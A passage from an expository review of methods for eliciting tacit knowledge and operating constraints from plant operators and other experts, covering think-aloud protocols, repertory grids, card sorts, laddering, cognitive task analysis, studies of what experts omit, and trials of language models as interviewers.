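Unfamiliar events would be the most informative to record, but Rasmussen found it difficult to collect enough of them from operating plants. He turned to electronics technicians, who more often face unfamiliar problems when looking for faults, and analysed 40 of their protocols in detail. These contained the reasoning that was missing from the operators' protocols. In the workshop, the technicians typically took a rapid series of readings and judged each one separately. When taking a reading was unpleasant or risky, they thought carefully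 about how the equipment worked. They also stuck to familiar search routines even when they could have found a short cut by considering the information they already had.

The technicians' change of method suggests that engineers should be wary of using think-aloud protocols from calm shifts to predict how operators will reason in a dangerous one. Rasmussen concluded that, in most circumstances, protocols from process operators can serve only as a guide to what the operators are doing.

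### Making operators ask for each reading

To get operators to reveal more, Duncan developed a task in which they diagnose a fault using a simulated control panel with no readings on its instruments. The experimenter gives them each piece of information about the plant only when they request it. The sequence of requests shows what they consider worth knowing and when. If an operator always asks about a tank's level before considering a pump, for example, the experimenter can discuss that habit with them. Praetorius and Duncan report that this helped operators state rules of thumb they would otherwise have struggled to put into words.

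The researchers then taught the rules to novices, much as Stanley and colleagues later did with the sugar factory, and tested whether the novices could diagnose faults they had not seen before. An engineer could test constraints the same way, by having someone new to the plant follow them and checking whether that person avoids the situations the operator would avoid.

However, in *A Simulator and Training Technique for Diagnosing Plant Failures from Control Panels*, Duncan and Shepherd (1975) warn that both the blank panel and thinking aloud bias the description of problem solving, because operators have to report information one item at a time. An experienced operator may take in a whole panel at a glance and recognise a pattern. The limit they respect may then be on a combination of readings, which a list of separate requests would break up.

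### Whether talking changes the work

If thinking aloud changes how people perform, the record describes a task they do not normally do. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants to test this. On average, thinking aloud had almost no effect on how well people performed, but asking them to describe or explain their thoughts improved their performance. Both tended to slow people down. These results agree with Ericsson and Simon's theory.

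An average near zero can still hide effects in particular tasks. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, gave 24 students four kinds of problem, each with 45 test trials. Thinking aloud changed accuracy in two of them, in opposite directions:

| Task | Change in accuracy when thinking aloud | Change in time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two gambles | 20 percentage points higher | 22% longer |
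| Adding three three-digit numbers in the head | 14 points lower | 7% longer (not significant) |
| Solving anagrams | No significant change | 44% longer |
| Completing a pattern of figures | No significant change | 7% longer (not significant) |

Thinking aloud did not significantly change accuracy across the four tasks combined. The theory gave some reason to expect it to interfere with the addition, which puts a heavy load on short-term memory, but not with the gambles. Only six students did each task aloud, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain. Russo and colleagues recommend including a silent group in each new study, because nobody can yet predict which tasks thinking aloud will affect.

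They suggest that students may have taken more care over the gambles because they knew others would hear their mistakes. Similarly, a control room operator who knows managers may hear the tape has a reason to follow the official procedure more closely than usual. The engineer might then record the manual's limits and miss the ones operators use. The loss of speed from thinking aloud matters less in a process that needs ten actions an hour, but it could matter a great deal in an emergency.

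Russo and colleagues also tested reports that students gave immediately after solving a problem in silence. When students could see only their answer, they reported 25% fewer thoughts about the addition problems than students who had thought aloud, and 74% fewer about the patterns. When they could see the original addition problem, they made an average of 13.3 statements, compared with 10.1 from those who had thought aloud. Russo and colleagues attribute the missing statements to forgetting and the extra ones to students making up plausible steps. They had no perfect record of anyone's thoughts, so the comparison shows only that the reports differ.

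Replaying an event from the plant's records before asking the operator about it helps them remember, but it also gives them material to work out what they ought to have been thinking. Praetorius and Olsen had promising results when they went through videotapes of fault-finding with people they had first trained to separate observations from inferences. Where possible, an engineer could also record operators thinking aloud during the event and compare the two accounts.

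### Limits that come up and limits that do not

Protocol analysis is best at revealing constraints that operators are actively working to meet. At the steelworks, these included the half-hour allowance, the order in which to cut the furnaces, and when a temporary excess was acceptable. A learned controller would need both the priorities and the exceptions, which a list of limits could easily omit. Without the exceptions, its designers might prohibit actions that the best operators take.

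Thinking aloud is much worse at revealing what operators avoid out of habit. The night shift that avoids one combination of pump and valve will probably not think of it during a recording. An engineer may learn more by recording an experienced operator supervising a trainee, because the operator has to say something when the trainee reaches for the valve.

Rare events are even harder to capture. If a limit matters once a year at a plant with three shifts a day, an engineer who records ten shifts has about a 1% chance of capturing that event. A simulator can produce rare events on demand, but only those that somebody thought to build into it.

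Engineers can also ask operators what they would do in a situation that has never arisen. Ericsson and Simon treat such questions as a separate category because the operator has no thoughts from that situation to remember. Engineers should therefore keep these answers separate from what operators said during real work, and test them before turning them into constraints.

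## Repertory grids, sorting and laddering, and experiments that compare them

Thinking aloud records only what the operator is working on, so it misses limits that do not come up. An engineer can set an unfamiliar task that makes the operator compare situations, including rare ones. Shadbolt, in *Eliciting Expertise*, calls such methods contrived. Interviews and thinking aloud are natural methods, because experts already talk about their work in roughly those ways. The best-known contrived methods are the repertory grid (a table in which experts rate cases on distinctions they have drawn), card sorting and laddering.

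### Kelly's grid

George Kelly, a clinical psychologist, published the repertory grid in 1955. He believed that people understand and predict events through constructs, distinctions with two opposite ends, such as considerate and inconsiderate. His patients compared people they knew, such as their mother, a best friend and someone they found threatening. Kelly hoped the comparisons would get past patients' defences and bring out distinctions they would not have volunteered.

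Brian Gaines and Mildred Shaw suggested in 1980 that the same method could help to build expert systems. John Boose of Boeing worked independently on the idea and in 1984 reported success with it in a wide range of industrial projects. When operators have trouble explaining what they know, the cause is more likely to be long practice than defensiveness. But Gaines and Shaw point out in *Knowledge Acquisition Tools based on Personal Construct Psychology* that experts often find it easier to supply a few telling cases than to describe their whole subject in general terms.

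Shaw and Gaines (1987), in *KITTEN*, describe how to fill in a grid:

1. The expert chooses about six to twelve cases, called elements. They should be of the same kind and cover the topic as fully as possible. For an operator, they could be plant states, alarms or actions.
2. The engineer, or a program, presents three elements and asks in what way two are alike and different from the third. Three is the smallest number that can show both a similarity and a difference.
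3. The expert names the two ends of this distinction, which becomes a construct, and rates every element on it, often from 1 to 5.
4. The expert repeats the second and third steps with other sets of three.

Shaw's *Interactive Knowledge Elicitation* includes part of a session with her program PEGASUS about how businesses keep records. The first three elements were selling newspapers from a stand, selling antiques in a market and selling custom-made curtains. The user picked newspapers as the odd one out, because a newspaper seller has many copies of the same object while the other two sell different objects. The user then rated all ten elements on that construct, giving, for example, a 1 to hiring out a car and a 5 to supplying electricity.

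### One distinction or two?

As constructs accumulate, PEGASUS also checks for pairs on which the elements have nearly the same ratings. In an invented example, an operator at a water works has rated five plant states on two constructs.

| Plant state | Plenty of time (1) to little time (5) | I would leave it (1) to I would step in (5) |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks full at dawn | 1 | 1 |
| Level falling during the morning peak | 2 | 1 |
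| Level at 4 metres with the largest pump out of service | 4 | 4 |
| Level falling faster than demand can explain | 5 | 4 |
| Level at 3.2 metres and a main has burst | 5 | 5 |

The ratings differ by 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, which adds up to 2. Two ratings on this scale can differ by at most 4, so the largest possible total for five states is 20. In general, for n elements with ratings xᵢ and yᵢ, a simple measure of the match is

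match = 1 − Σ|xᵢ − yᵢ| / 4n

Here it is 1 − 2/20, or 90%. Random ratings would match at 60% on average, so 90% is high, but with only five states it could be a coincidence.

The match may mean that the operator is using one distinction rather than two, and that "I would step in" just means that time is short. In such cases PEGASUS prompts the user for a new element that separates the two constructs, as it did in Shaw's session at a match of 75%. Here the operator would have to think of a state with little time in which they would still do nothing, or one with plenty of time in which they would step in at once.

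Suppose the operator's night shift avoids running one pump with a certain valve half closed, because the pipe shakes. That state fits the second description. The operator rates it 1 for time and 5 for stepping in, and the match drops to 1 − 6/24, or 75%. The engineer has now learned of a limit unrelated to tank levels, which the operator would probably not have mentioned while thinking aloud. The method does not guarantee this, since the operator still has to remember the combination, but the question gives them a reason to try.

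If the operator cannot think of a state that separates the two constructs, the constructs may be two names for one distinction, or the operator may have failed to recall an exception. Gaines and Shaw describe this kind of feedback as a way to point out correlations that might be spurious and would lead to incorrect rules later.

PEGASUS makes the same comparison between elements. In one grid, selling newspapers and supplying electricity matched at 87%, so the program prompted the user for a construct that would separate them. If two plant states match on every construct so far but an operator would treat them differently, the operator is using a cue that the grid does not yet contain. A learned controller may not have that cue as an input either.

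A construct like "I would leave it / I would step in" points most directly to a limit. In the example, the limit lies between the second state and the third. The engineer could add states in between, such as a level of 5 metres with all the pumps working, until the rating changes from one side to the other. Ratings of 3 deserve particular attention because Shaw noticed that middle ratings often stood for mixed cases. In car hire, for example, some customers pay cash and others use a credit card, and the grid did not record the difference. She planned to have the program query such ratings. An operator who gives a 3 for stepping in probably means "it depends", and the constraint should include whatever it depends on.

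Two operators can also fill in grids for the same elements, after which each is given the other's constructs without the ratings and tries to reproduce those ratings. Shaw and Gaines, in *Comparing Constructions through the Web*, call it "conflict" when two people use the same term for different distinctions, and "correspondence" when they use different terms for the same distinction. Conflict is the greater danger when writing constraints. For example, two shifts may both say that they never run a furnace "hot" but mean temperatures fifty degrees apart.

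### Are sets of three worth the trouble?

Bradshaw, Ford and colleagues (1993), in *Beyond the Repertory Grid*, advise against skipping the sets of three and asking experts to list the things they consider. In their experience, experts who list terms freely produce many descriptions but fewer useful distinctions. For example, one physician who diagnosed abnormal movements of the heart wall did not put the key diagnostic sign, a "blue finger", into words until he completed a grid.

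The printed grid from that case has eight heart conditions and six constructs. The construct "blue finger" has the same ratings as the one that separates concentric from asynchronous movement. A program like PEGASUS would have prompted the physician to say whether these were two signs or one.

This is a single striking case, and a physician might also have mentioned the sign in a good interview. Nicholson (1992), in *Knowledge Acquisition for Knowledge-Based Systems*, ran a controlled comparison. He wrote a program that elicited knowledge without a knowledge engineer present, using either the repertory grid or a more direct method. In the direct method, people listed the relevant attributes and their possible values, then described at least one example of each kind of object. With both methods, an algorithm turned the answers into rules by looking for the questions that best separated the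 cases.

Nicholson asked 32 volunteers to use both methods, about ten days apart, on eight everyday objects. To test the rules, the program made up descriptions by combining attributes at random. The volunteer named the object that each description fitted, and Nicholson counted how often the rules gave the same answer. The results for the 22 people who completed both sessions were:

| | Repertory grid | Attributes and examples |
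|---|---|---|
| Agreement between rules and volunteer | 72% | 77% (difference not significant) |
| Time to find constructs or attributes | 11.7 minutes | 9.3 minutes |
| Total time | 36.1 minutes | 31.1 minutes |

Both differences in time were significant. Nicholson had expected the sets of three to make distinctions easier to find, but they made them harder to find. He suspected that people became frustrated near the end of the grid, when the program kept showing them similar sets of three because it still could not separate one or two pairs. Telling them which pair still needed a distinction might have helped. The grid also tended to produce negative constructs, such as "non-metallic / metallic", which take more thought to use.

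I would not give up on sets of three because of this result. Kelly designed the grid for knowledge that people have trouble expressing, and hardly anyone has trouble saying how everyday objects differ. The test also compared the rules with the same volunteer's answers a few minutes later, so it measured consistency more than truth. The result does show that the grid has a drawback, and that engineers should not assume it draws more knowledge out of people when the subject is easy to talk about.

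### Sorting cards

In a card sort, the expert sorts cards, each labeled with the name of one case, into groups. The expert names the groups, then sorts the same cards again on a different basis, and continues until they can't think of a new one.

In an example from Shadbolt, a geologist sorted 18 igneous rocks seven times, by grain size, colour, where the rock formed, olivine content, quartz content, silica content and density. An engineer can read a rule for each rock from the results. The rule for andesite has seven conditions, including fine grain and medium colour, though Shadbolt notes that several may be redundant. The geologist put dunite, lherzolite and peridotite in the same group in all seven sorts, so no rule based on these sorts could tell them apart.

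The cards can also name actions or goals. An operator could sort actions into those they would take at any time, those they would take only after asking someone, and those they would never take. This might separate the two uses of "we never do that", because a card for restarting a pump could go in the second pile and one for emptying a tank in the third. But Shadbolt warns that experts may simplify when they sort and leave out important caveats, which for a constraint are the exceptions. He therefore recommends recording what experts say while they handle the cards.

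### Laddering

Laddering starts from one item and uses set questions to move up, down and sideways from it. Dennis Hinkle developed the technique in 1965, using "why" and "how" questions to find out how a person's constructs depend on one another. In Shadbolt's version, the engineer moves down by asking for examples of an item, sideways by asking for alternatives to it, and up by asking what several items have in common. The engineer can also ask how the expert recognises an item, or what the key difference between two items is. The answers go into a diagram that both people can see.

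Laddering could help an engineer get from one prohibition to others like it. Suppose an operator says that a certain pump must not restart within an hour. The engineer asks why, and the operator says that a restart sends a pressure surge down the pipe. The engineer then asks what else causes a surge, and the operator mentions closing a valve too quickly, which gives the engineer a second prohibition.

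Laddering relies on the operator's stated reason, which may be plausible but wrong, as in Nisbett and Wilson's studies. If the operator had wrongly said that a restart overheats the motor, the engineer would have asked what else overheats motors. The resulting diagram would have been based on a mistake, and the engineer might never have heard about the valve.

### The Nottingham experiments

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, researchers at the University of Nottingham and their partners ran most of the experiments that compare these methods. *The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques* (Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues, 1990) compared a structured interview, protocol analysis, a card sort and laddering. The participants were eight archaeologists who identified flint tools and eight who identified pottery. Each archaeologist used one natural method and then one contrived method.

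To compare the results, the researchers rewrote everything the experts had said as rules in plain English, of the form "IF this AND this THEN that". They counted the conditions in these rules and divided by the time it took to get them:

gain per minute = conditions ÷ (minutes with the expert + minutes of transcribing and coding)

Suppose an hour of thinking aloud yields 90 conditions after four hours of transcribing and coding, while a half-hour card sort yields 40 after ten minutes of coding. Thinking aloud produces more than twice as many conditions, but counting both the session and the processing afterwards, its gain is 0.3 conditions per minute, compared with 1.0 for the card sort.

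By this measure, protocol analysis was the least efficient of the four methods. In their review of the Nottingham work, *The experimental evaluation of knowledge acquisition techniques and methods*, Shadbolt, O'Hara and Crow (1999) add that it eventually captured a lot of knowledge, some of it hard to get any other way. It scored low largely because turning talk into rules took so much effort. Software can now transcribe speech almost immediately, which should narrow the gap.

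Counting conditions also gives them all the same weight. An engineer who wants constraints would rather have one condition about a valve that must never close while a certain pump is on than fifty about normal running. Two methods with the same gain per minute could differ greatly in how many prohibitions they bring out, and the Nottingham researchers did not count prohibitions separately.

Schweickert, Burton and colleagues (1987), in *Comparing knowledge elicitation techniques*, studied a more industrial problem, choosing lighting for inspecting manufactured goods. They used a structured interview, a card sort and a version of "twenty questions", in which the expert must ask for each fact about a hidden problem, much as in Duncan's blank control panel. In one exchange, which Shadbolt prints, the hidden problem was finding pencil marks on dark wood. The expert asked whether it was a manufacturing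 job, how large the object was and what colour the wood was, and then identified contrast as the difficulty.

The interview and the twenty questions produced about the same number of rules, and the card sort produced fewer. Two knowledge engineers separately extracted rules from the interview and the twenty questions, and agreed slightly more often about the interview. Schweickert and colleagues could put a smaller share of the rules from twenty questions into a working expert system. When they later sent the expert the rules both engineers had agreed on, she approved about the same proportion from each method. According to Shadbolt, her opinion of a method did not indicate how much it had produced. Shadbolt has found that experts often think they are doing badly at contrived tasks when they are not. An engineer should therefore hesitate to drop a card sort just because the operator finds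 it silly.

Corbridge, Rugg and colleagues (1994), in *Laddering*, tried to improve the yield of laddering with eight experts on metal corrosion. They repeated the sessions and showed the experts the rules already collected from them, but neither helped. In a second experiment, 32 final-year medical students worked on diagnosing abdominal illness, and laddering was the most productive of four methods. This agreed with the earlier experiments on classifying objects.

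The exact form of a method seems to matter less than the choice of method. *A comparison of sorting techniques in knowledge acquisition* (Rugg, Corbridge and colleagues, 1992) compared sorting real objects, cards and on-screen labels, and found no significant difference in the types of knowledge they produced. The researchers were able to use 75 participants, an unusually large number, because they chose a subject on which everyone is an expert, identifying fruit.

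### Too few experts, and results that did not repeat

Shadbolt and colleagues, who had run many of these experiments, are frank about their weaknesses. Experts are scarce and expensive, so samples are small. With eight archaeologists for each subject and four combinations of methods, an even split leaves two people per combination, and one unusually talkative archaeologist could make a method look good. Some of the patterns did differ between flints and pottery.

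Burton and colleagues found that showing experts their own rules affected how much they produced afterwards, but a 1993 study with 24 experts, three times as many, found no such effect. Several studies, with students as well as experts, found protocol analysis relatively inefficient. I would trust that result within its limits and treat finer differences between methods as unsettled.

The researchers could have had larger samples by using students, or easy topics such as fruit. But students may not think like experts, and recognising fruit doesn't take years of learning. Shadbolt and colleagues suggest running the same experiment with both students and experts to see whether the results agree.

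### Nothing to score the answers against

It is harder to know how much a method has missed. To work out what share of an expert's knowledge an interview has recovered, a researcher needs a complete list of that knowledge, which Shadbolt and colleagues call a "gold standard". A researcher who already had this list would have little reason to hold the interview. With real experts, there is usually nobody more expert who could supply it.

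Studying students avoids this problem, because their teachers know what they should know. In a 1987 experiment, 32 geology students identified igneous rocks, and the researchers compared what each student said with what students were supposed to know. Together, the students covered the subject well, but a typical individual covered only about 30% of it. Yet they misidentified very few rocks while thinking aloud, so they evidently used a good deal of knowledge they never mentioned. A similar experiment with 32 geography students gave broadly similar results.

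This is a strong reason to question several operators. If each operator mentioned a random 30% of the limits at a plant, five operators would together mention about 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). Real operators will mention fewer because they trained one another and take the same things for granted, so a limit that everyone keeps without thinking could be missing from all five lists.

Knowledge can also be lost when engineers turn an expert's words into a knowledge base. Shadbolt and colleagues describe an experiment in which 29 experienced knowledge engineers had three hours to build a knowledge base from two transcripts about lung diseases. The researchers scored the results against a prepared list of everything the transcripts contained. Engineers who worked without a guide did best, but still missed more than half of the separate pieces of knowledge. They found 41% of them, and 75% of the diseases.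 Those who received a detailed model of how diagnosis works found 34% and 55%, and those who received a simpler scheme found 28% and 50%. The groups were small and not perfectly matched, and the engineers might have done better with models they already knew.

A plausible list of constraints is also weak evidence that a method has captured what operators know. Burton and colleagues put people who knew nothing about a subject through the same elicitation methods as the experts, and the novices produced plausible knowledge bases from common sense alone. An office worker who has never seen a waterworks could likewise say that the tanks must not overflow or run dry and that nobody should run a broken pump. A quick check would be to elicit constraints from such a person first and then see what the operators add. If they add very little, either the plant is simple or the method is missing what the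 operators know.

Occasionally, a subject already has a standard set of distinctions against which people's grids can be compared. Shaw used one in her work on business records, which analysts had already reduced to seven distinctions, such as whether the customer pays cash or receives a bill. She compared the grids of eight people with this list. Two businessmen's grids were close to it, as expected, but so was the grid of a visual arts student. Shaw asked about the student's background and learned that she had spent 25 years as an administrative secretary in an insurance organisation. The study was small, but the comparison did pick out someone whose relevant experience was not apparent from her current occupation.

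Researchers have also had little incentive to score their own methods. In the 1990s they set one another a series of shared test problems called Sisyphus. The third problem was the first to have its scoring criteria announced in advance, and fewer groups took part than in either of the first two. Shadbolt and colleagues attribute the low turnout to the amount of unfunded work and the risk of an unfavourable public comparison.

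### What changes with time

In nearly all the Nottingham tasks, the expert only had to judge an object's present condition, as when an archaeologist examines a flint or a corrosion expert names the type of corrosion in a pipe. An operator, by contrast, deals with a process that changes while they think about it and responds to what they do, sometimes hours later.

The steelworks that Bainbridge studied is a good test of how far a grid could go. If pₜ is the power in minute t, the half-hour limit was

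(p₁ + p₂ + … + p₃₀) / 30 ≤ 50 MW

With power at 60 MW, an operator would step in unless usage had been low so far or a furnace was about to finish a stage. A grid has room for only one rating of this plant state, so the operator might give it a 3, and the engineer would have to ask what the rating depends on.

The engineer could replace that element with two more detailed ones, "60 MW, with a furnace about to stop drawing power" and "60 MW, with no change due". The operator could rate these easily, and comparing them would show that the coming change matters. But a grid can include the past and the near future only in the description of a case, so somebody first has to suspect that the change matters and write it into the elements.

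A construct such as "I would step in" also does not specify which action the operator would take, how soon, or in what order the steps have to come. The engineer still has to find the temperature or pressure that a rating of 4 corresponds to. Shaw and Gaines report Boose's own view that grids suit diagnosis and classification better than design and planning, and that they are hard to apply to causal or strategic knowledge. Boose and others later showed that many problems that had seemed unsuitable could be handled with grids once someone had restated them in that form.

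The low ranking of protocol analysis may not apply to control either. Shadbolt describes its particular strength as showing when and how experts use their knowledge, and timing hardly matters in classifying flints. At the steelworks, a card sort would have been much quicker than transcripts, but a temporary excess of power would probably have ended up in the pile marked "step in", even though experienced operators knew to wait it out.

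## Cognitive task analysis and studies of what experts leave out

Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview and observation methods for finding the cues, judgements and decisions behind skilled work. In much of it, an interviewer picks one event that an operator remembers and goes through it with them in order, instead of asking them to rate or sort cases.

The term "cognitive task analysis" dates from the late 1970s, according to Militello (2026) in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*. Machines were taking over physical, repetitive work, and analysts who recorded only visible actions were missing a growing share of the work that remained. Militello, who helped develop one cognitive task analysis method, cites a review of over 100 of them.

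*Cognitive Task Analysis* (Brown, Power and Gore, 2024) divides the method into eliciting knowledge, analysing it and presenting it in a form that others can use. The paper also distinguishes it from the older critical incident technique, which establishes what a person did in an incident, whereas cognitive task analysis uses the incident to find out how the person was thinking. An engineer who wants constraints mostly needs to know how the operator was thinking, because the plant's log already records the actions.

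### Going back over one incident

Gary Klein and colleagues described the critical decision method in 1989. The interviewer asks an expert to recall a hard incident and spends up to two hours on it, going over the same events several times:

1. The expert tells the story from beginning to end.
2. The two of them build a timeline, which the expert corrects.
3. The interviewer stops at each decision and asks what the expert noticed, what they took it to mean and what else they considered. Hoffman (2005), in *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis*, gives wording for a shorter version, with questions about what information the expert used, where it came from and how the case compared with typical ones.
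4. The interviewer changes one detail at a time and asks "what if?"

The fourth pass can reveal limits that never took effect. In this invented example, a waterworks operator recalls a night when a main burst.

| Time | Event | What the operator noticed | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | Tank level starts to drop | Night demand could not explain the speed | Called the repair crew |
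| 02:50 | Crew shuts off the burst main | Level steady at 3.4 metres | Started the smallest pump |
| 03:50 | Level reaches 3.6 metres | Nothing unusual | Switched to the largest pump |

If the engineer had asked for the rules of the job, the operator would probably have said that the tanks must stay above 3 metres, which is already in the manual. The timeline shows that the operator started with the smallest pump even though the level was close to the minimum. The manual doesn't explain that choice, and the operator says it seemed sensible.

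The interviewer then asks, "What if you had started the largest pump straight away?" The operator explains that the pipe up to the tanks is old iron. A sudden rush of water after a quiet night would have stripped rust from the inside and given the town brown water by breakfast. No operator at this works would start the largest pump first, so this one had not thought it needed forbidding. A learned controller rewarded for refilling the tanks quickly might start that pump first.

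Asking the operator about two other situations brings the remark closer to a constraint. If the level had been 2.5 metres, the operator would have used the largest pump and put up with the complaints, so the reserve of water takes priority over its colour. If another large pump had been running all evening, using the largest pump would not have mattered, because the flow would already have been high. The limit is therefore on how suddenly the flow rises, and a rule against using the largest pump would have been wrong in both cases.

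Like other answers about hypothetical events, these need testing. The interviewer should ask whether the operator has ever seen a fast start turn the water brown and, if so, go through that incident too. If the operator only heard about it from a predecessor, the engineer could raise the flow in small steps and measure how cloudy the water gets.

Some evidence suggests that the method produces sound accounts. Militello describes a 1987 study in which people reported an incident the same way three and five months after the first interview. That rules out stories made up on the spot, although people can also repeat a wrong explanation consistently. In other studies, an independent group of nurses judged findings from critical decision interviews to be accurate, useful and specific, and the findings included expertise missing from existing training materials.

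Some of what experts know could hardly go into official documents. Hoffman describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by counting how many floors of the buildings in the city centre she could see. If the tenth floor was still hidden at ten in the morning, pilots would not take off until after lunch.

Hoffman adds that process-control engineers often bend rules and depart from procedures to get their work done. An operator may not want to admit this to an interviewer hired by the company. If one does, the interviewer learns that the plant runs outside one of its written limits, and managers must decide whether the controller should follow the written limit or the actual practice.

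### A version for people who are not psychologists

The critical decision method takes practice to use well, and new interviewers find it hard to choose a suitable incident. The US Navy wanted a method its course designers and instructors could use. Laura Militello and Robert Hutton responded in 1998 with applied cognitive task analysis, which has four parts. Commoncog's *An Easier Method for Extracting Tacit Knowledge* lists the questions for each part.

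The first part is a task diagram. The interviewer asks the expert to break the task into three to six steps and say which ones need difficult judgement or problem solving. This generally takes 20 minutes or less. A waterworks operator might list checking the night's demand, choosing pumps, watching the level and handing over to the next shift. The operator might then pick out choosing pumps and watching the level as difficult.

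The interviewer then carries out a knowledge audit on the difficult steps, asking for a real example of each of several aspects of expertise, such as noticing something that others missed, improvising, or spotting that something was wrong. An optional question covers times when the equipment indicated one thing and the expert judged another. The answers could be especially useful for a learned controller, which will rely on a faulty level sensor unless somebody has told its designers about the fault. After each example, the interviewer asks about cues, strategies, and the mistakes a less experienced person might have made.

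In the simulation interview, the interviewer supplies a challenging scenario for the expert to work through, so the expert doesn't have to remember a suitable incident. The expert lists the main events, and for each one the interviewer asks what the expert thinks is going on, what they would do, which cues matter and what a novice might get wrong. Militello and Hutton found that the scenario did not need realistic details, and that pencil and paper could be enough. Several experts can work through the same scenario, which shows where more than one response is acceptable.

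Finally, the interviewer combines the results in a cognitive demands table. Its headings vary with the project. An entry for the invented water works might look like this:

| Difficult element | Why it is difficult | Common errors | Cues and strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refilling the tanks after a burst | A low level calls for speed, but a sudden flow loosens rust | Starting the largest pump first | Check how long the pipe has been quiet; begin with a small pump unless the level is below 3 metres |

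The column of errors is the best place to start looking for constraints, because experts may find it easier to say what a trainee would do wrong than to list things they never consider doing themselves.

To evaluate the method, Militello gave psychology graduate students a six-hour workshop. Twelve of them then interviewed firefighters, and 11 interviewed naval electronic warfare technicians. Experts in those fields and cognitive psychologists rated the materials the students produced, and the findings suggest that the students had collected accurate, relevant information about how the interviewees thought. The ratings covered only what the students collected, so they don't measure how much the interviewees left out.

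*Developing cognitive task analysis and the importance of socio-cognitive competence/insight* (Gore, Banks and McDowall, 2018) describes a project in which three psychologists trained 25 engineering experts, who worked on making and managing petroleum additives, to interview their peers using cognitive task analysis. Colleagues know the vocabulary and can follow up technical remarks that a psychologist would not understand. But they also take the same things for granted as the person they are interviewing, so they may not think to ask, for example, why anyone starts with the smallest pump.

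### What surgeons left out when they taught

Researchers rarely have a gold standard for what experts should say, but *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) produced one for cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation in which a surgeon cuts into the front of the neck to open an airway. The researchers filmed three experts teaching the procedure and later interviewed them using cognitive task analysis. They also interviewed three more surgeons about it and drew up a list of 46 steps. They then compared the teaching transcripts with the list.

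| Type of step | Steps on the list | Average number omitted | Share omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Action | 27 | 14 | 51% |
| Decision | 5 | 3.6 | 73% |

The expert surgeons explained how to carry out an action only 13% of the time. They omitted decision steps more often than action steps. At a water works, "start the second pump" would be an action step, and "start it only if the level is still dropping" would be a decision step. Constraints resemble decision steps more than action steps.

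The experts covered 44% of the steps on average when they first described the procedure without prompts, and 66% after the interviewer's questions. The questions produced a large improvement, but the experts still left out about a third of the steps in an interview designed to recover them.

These figures could be too low because the list came from interviews, so it would not include a step that every surgeon had left out. They could also be too high because a transcript records only speech. A surgeon who showed students how to hold the scalpel without describing it would presumably have counted as leaving that out.

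### The 70% figure

People who write about training often say that experts leave out around 70% of what a learner needs, usually without citing the source. Johnson (2025), in *Cognitive Task Analysis in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, says experts omit up to 40–70% of key steps or cues, with empty brackets where the reference should be.

In the cricothyrotomy study, experts left out 71% of the knowledge steps and 73% of the decisions. Across all three types of step, they left out about 28 of the 46, or 60%. The figure for decisions comes from only three surgeons and five decisions, with 11 omissions out of a possible 15. If one surgeon had mentioned one more decision, it would have been 67%.

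Another likely source is a 2012 study in which Richard Clark and colleagues asked about ten surgeons to describe how to insert a shunt into an artery. Those who described it unaided left out nearly 70% of the decision steps. Together, the two studies involved fewer than twenty surgeons and two emergency procedures. The Nottingham participants also left out about 70% of what they were supposed to know, but they were geology students classifying rocks.

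None of the people in these studies ran an industrial plant. The studies give an engineer good reason to expect large gaps in what one operator says unprompted, but they do not justify concluding from a list of 30 limits that another 70 are missing.

### Asking several operators

The earlier sum for five operators works for any number of operators n, each of whom states a share p of the limits at a plant. If their omissions are independent, they together state

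1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.6, three operators would state 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936, or about 94%.

Operators with shared training leave out some of the same limits, so the true figure will be lower. As an extreme case, suppose a plant has 100 limits and all operators take the same 30 so much for granted that nobody mentions them. If each operator mentions each of the other 70 with a probability of 6/7, each still states 60 on average.

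| Operators interviewed | Limits found if omissions are independent | Limits found if nobody mentions 30 of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 84 | 69 |
| 3 | 94 | 70 |
| 5 | 99 | 70 |

Interviewers often stop when new interviews no longer add anything. The third operator adds ten limits in the first case but only about one in the second. The engineer would therefore be more confident that the list was complete at the second plant, even though it was missing 30 limits.

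The third operator should therefore have a different background from the first two. Someone who transferred from another plant may remember being surprised that nobody started the largest pump first. A recent trainee may remember being told off for starting it first. Maintenance staff see the damage that follows some operating decisions and have not learned the control room's habits.

### Why better training is indirect evidence

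Researchers have more often tested cognitive task analysis by its effect on training. In a 2013 meta-analysis, Tofel-Grehl and Feldon found that training based on it outperformed other training by an average of 0.87 standard deviations, which would place its average trainee above roughly 80% of the comparison group.

This is a large effect, but it may not all come from more complete knowledge. Feldon and Stowe point out in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts* that earlier studies confounded the source of the content with the design of the instruction. Trainees might have learned more because their course was better organised.

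Even a fair comparison would show only that one set of content was more useful than another. Trainees who learn 66% of the steps should do better than trainees who learn 44%, but both groups may be missing the same dangerous step. A test will not reveal that gap if the people who wrote it did not know about the step either. New operators also work beside experienced ones for years and can learn the remaining limits from them, a safety margin that a learned controller lacks.

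### Language models as interviewers

Interviewing every operator on every shift would take a lot of skilled time, and several groups have tried using language models as interviewers. In Roudiere and Lento's *From Tacit Knowledge to Structured Documents*, 12 employees of a consulting firm used such a system to report on their projects. One program asks the questions and a second drafts the report. A third scores the draft from 0 to 5 on each requirement and chooses which gap to ask about next.

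Sessions took 94 minutes on average, whereas employees had needed four to five hours to write a report by hand. The reports scored 6.84 out of 10, compared with 6.47 for earlier ones that a senior employee had rated as high quality. However, the model that gave these scores, Gemma 3, had also run the interviews and written the reports. Participants also found invented content. Seven of the 12 locked the entire section about their own tasks to make the interviewer move on.

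The third program can find gaps only in a list of requirements that somebody has already written. At the water works, it would keep asking until it had a minimum tank level, but it would not ask about rust, which isn't on the list.

Roudiere and Lento also summarise two other tests from 2025. In one, experts liked being interviewed by a ChatGPT-5 chatbot, but its summaries had gaps and occasionally included made-up details. The other tested LLMREI, which used GPT-4o to ask about software requirements. Over 33 simulated interviews, it made errors at about the same rate as trained human interviewers and captured about 70% of the intended requirements. But a simulated client can presumably state every requirement when asked, while an operator cannot.

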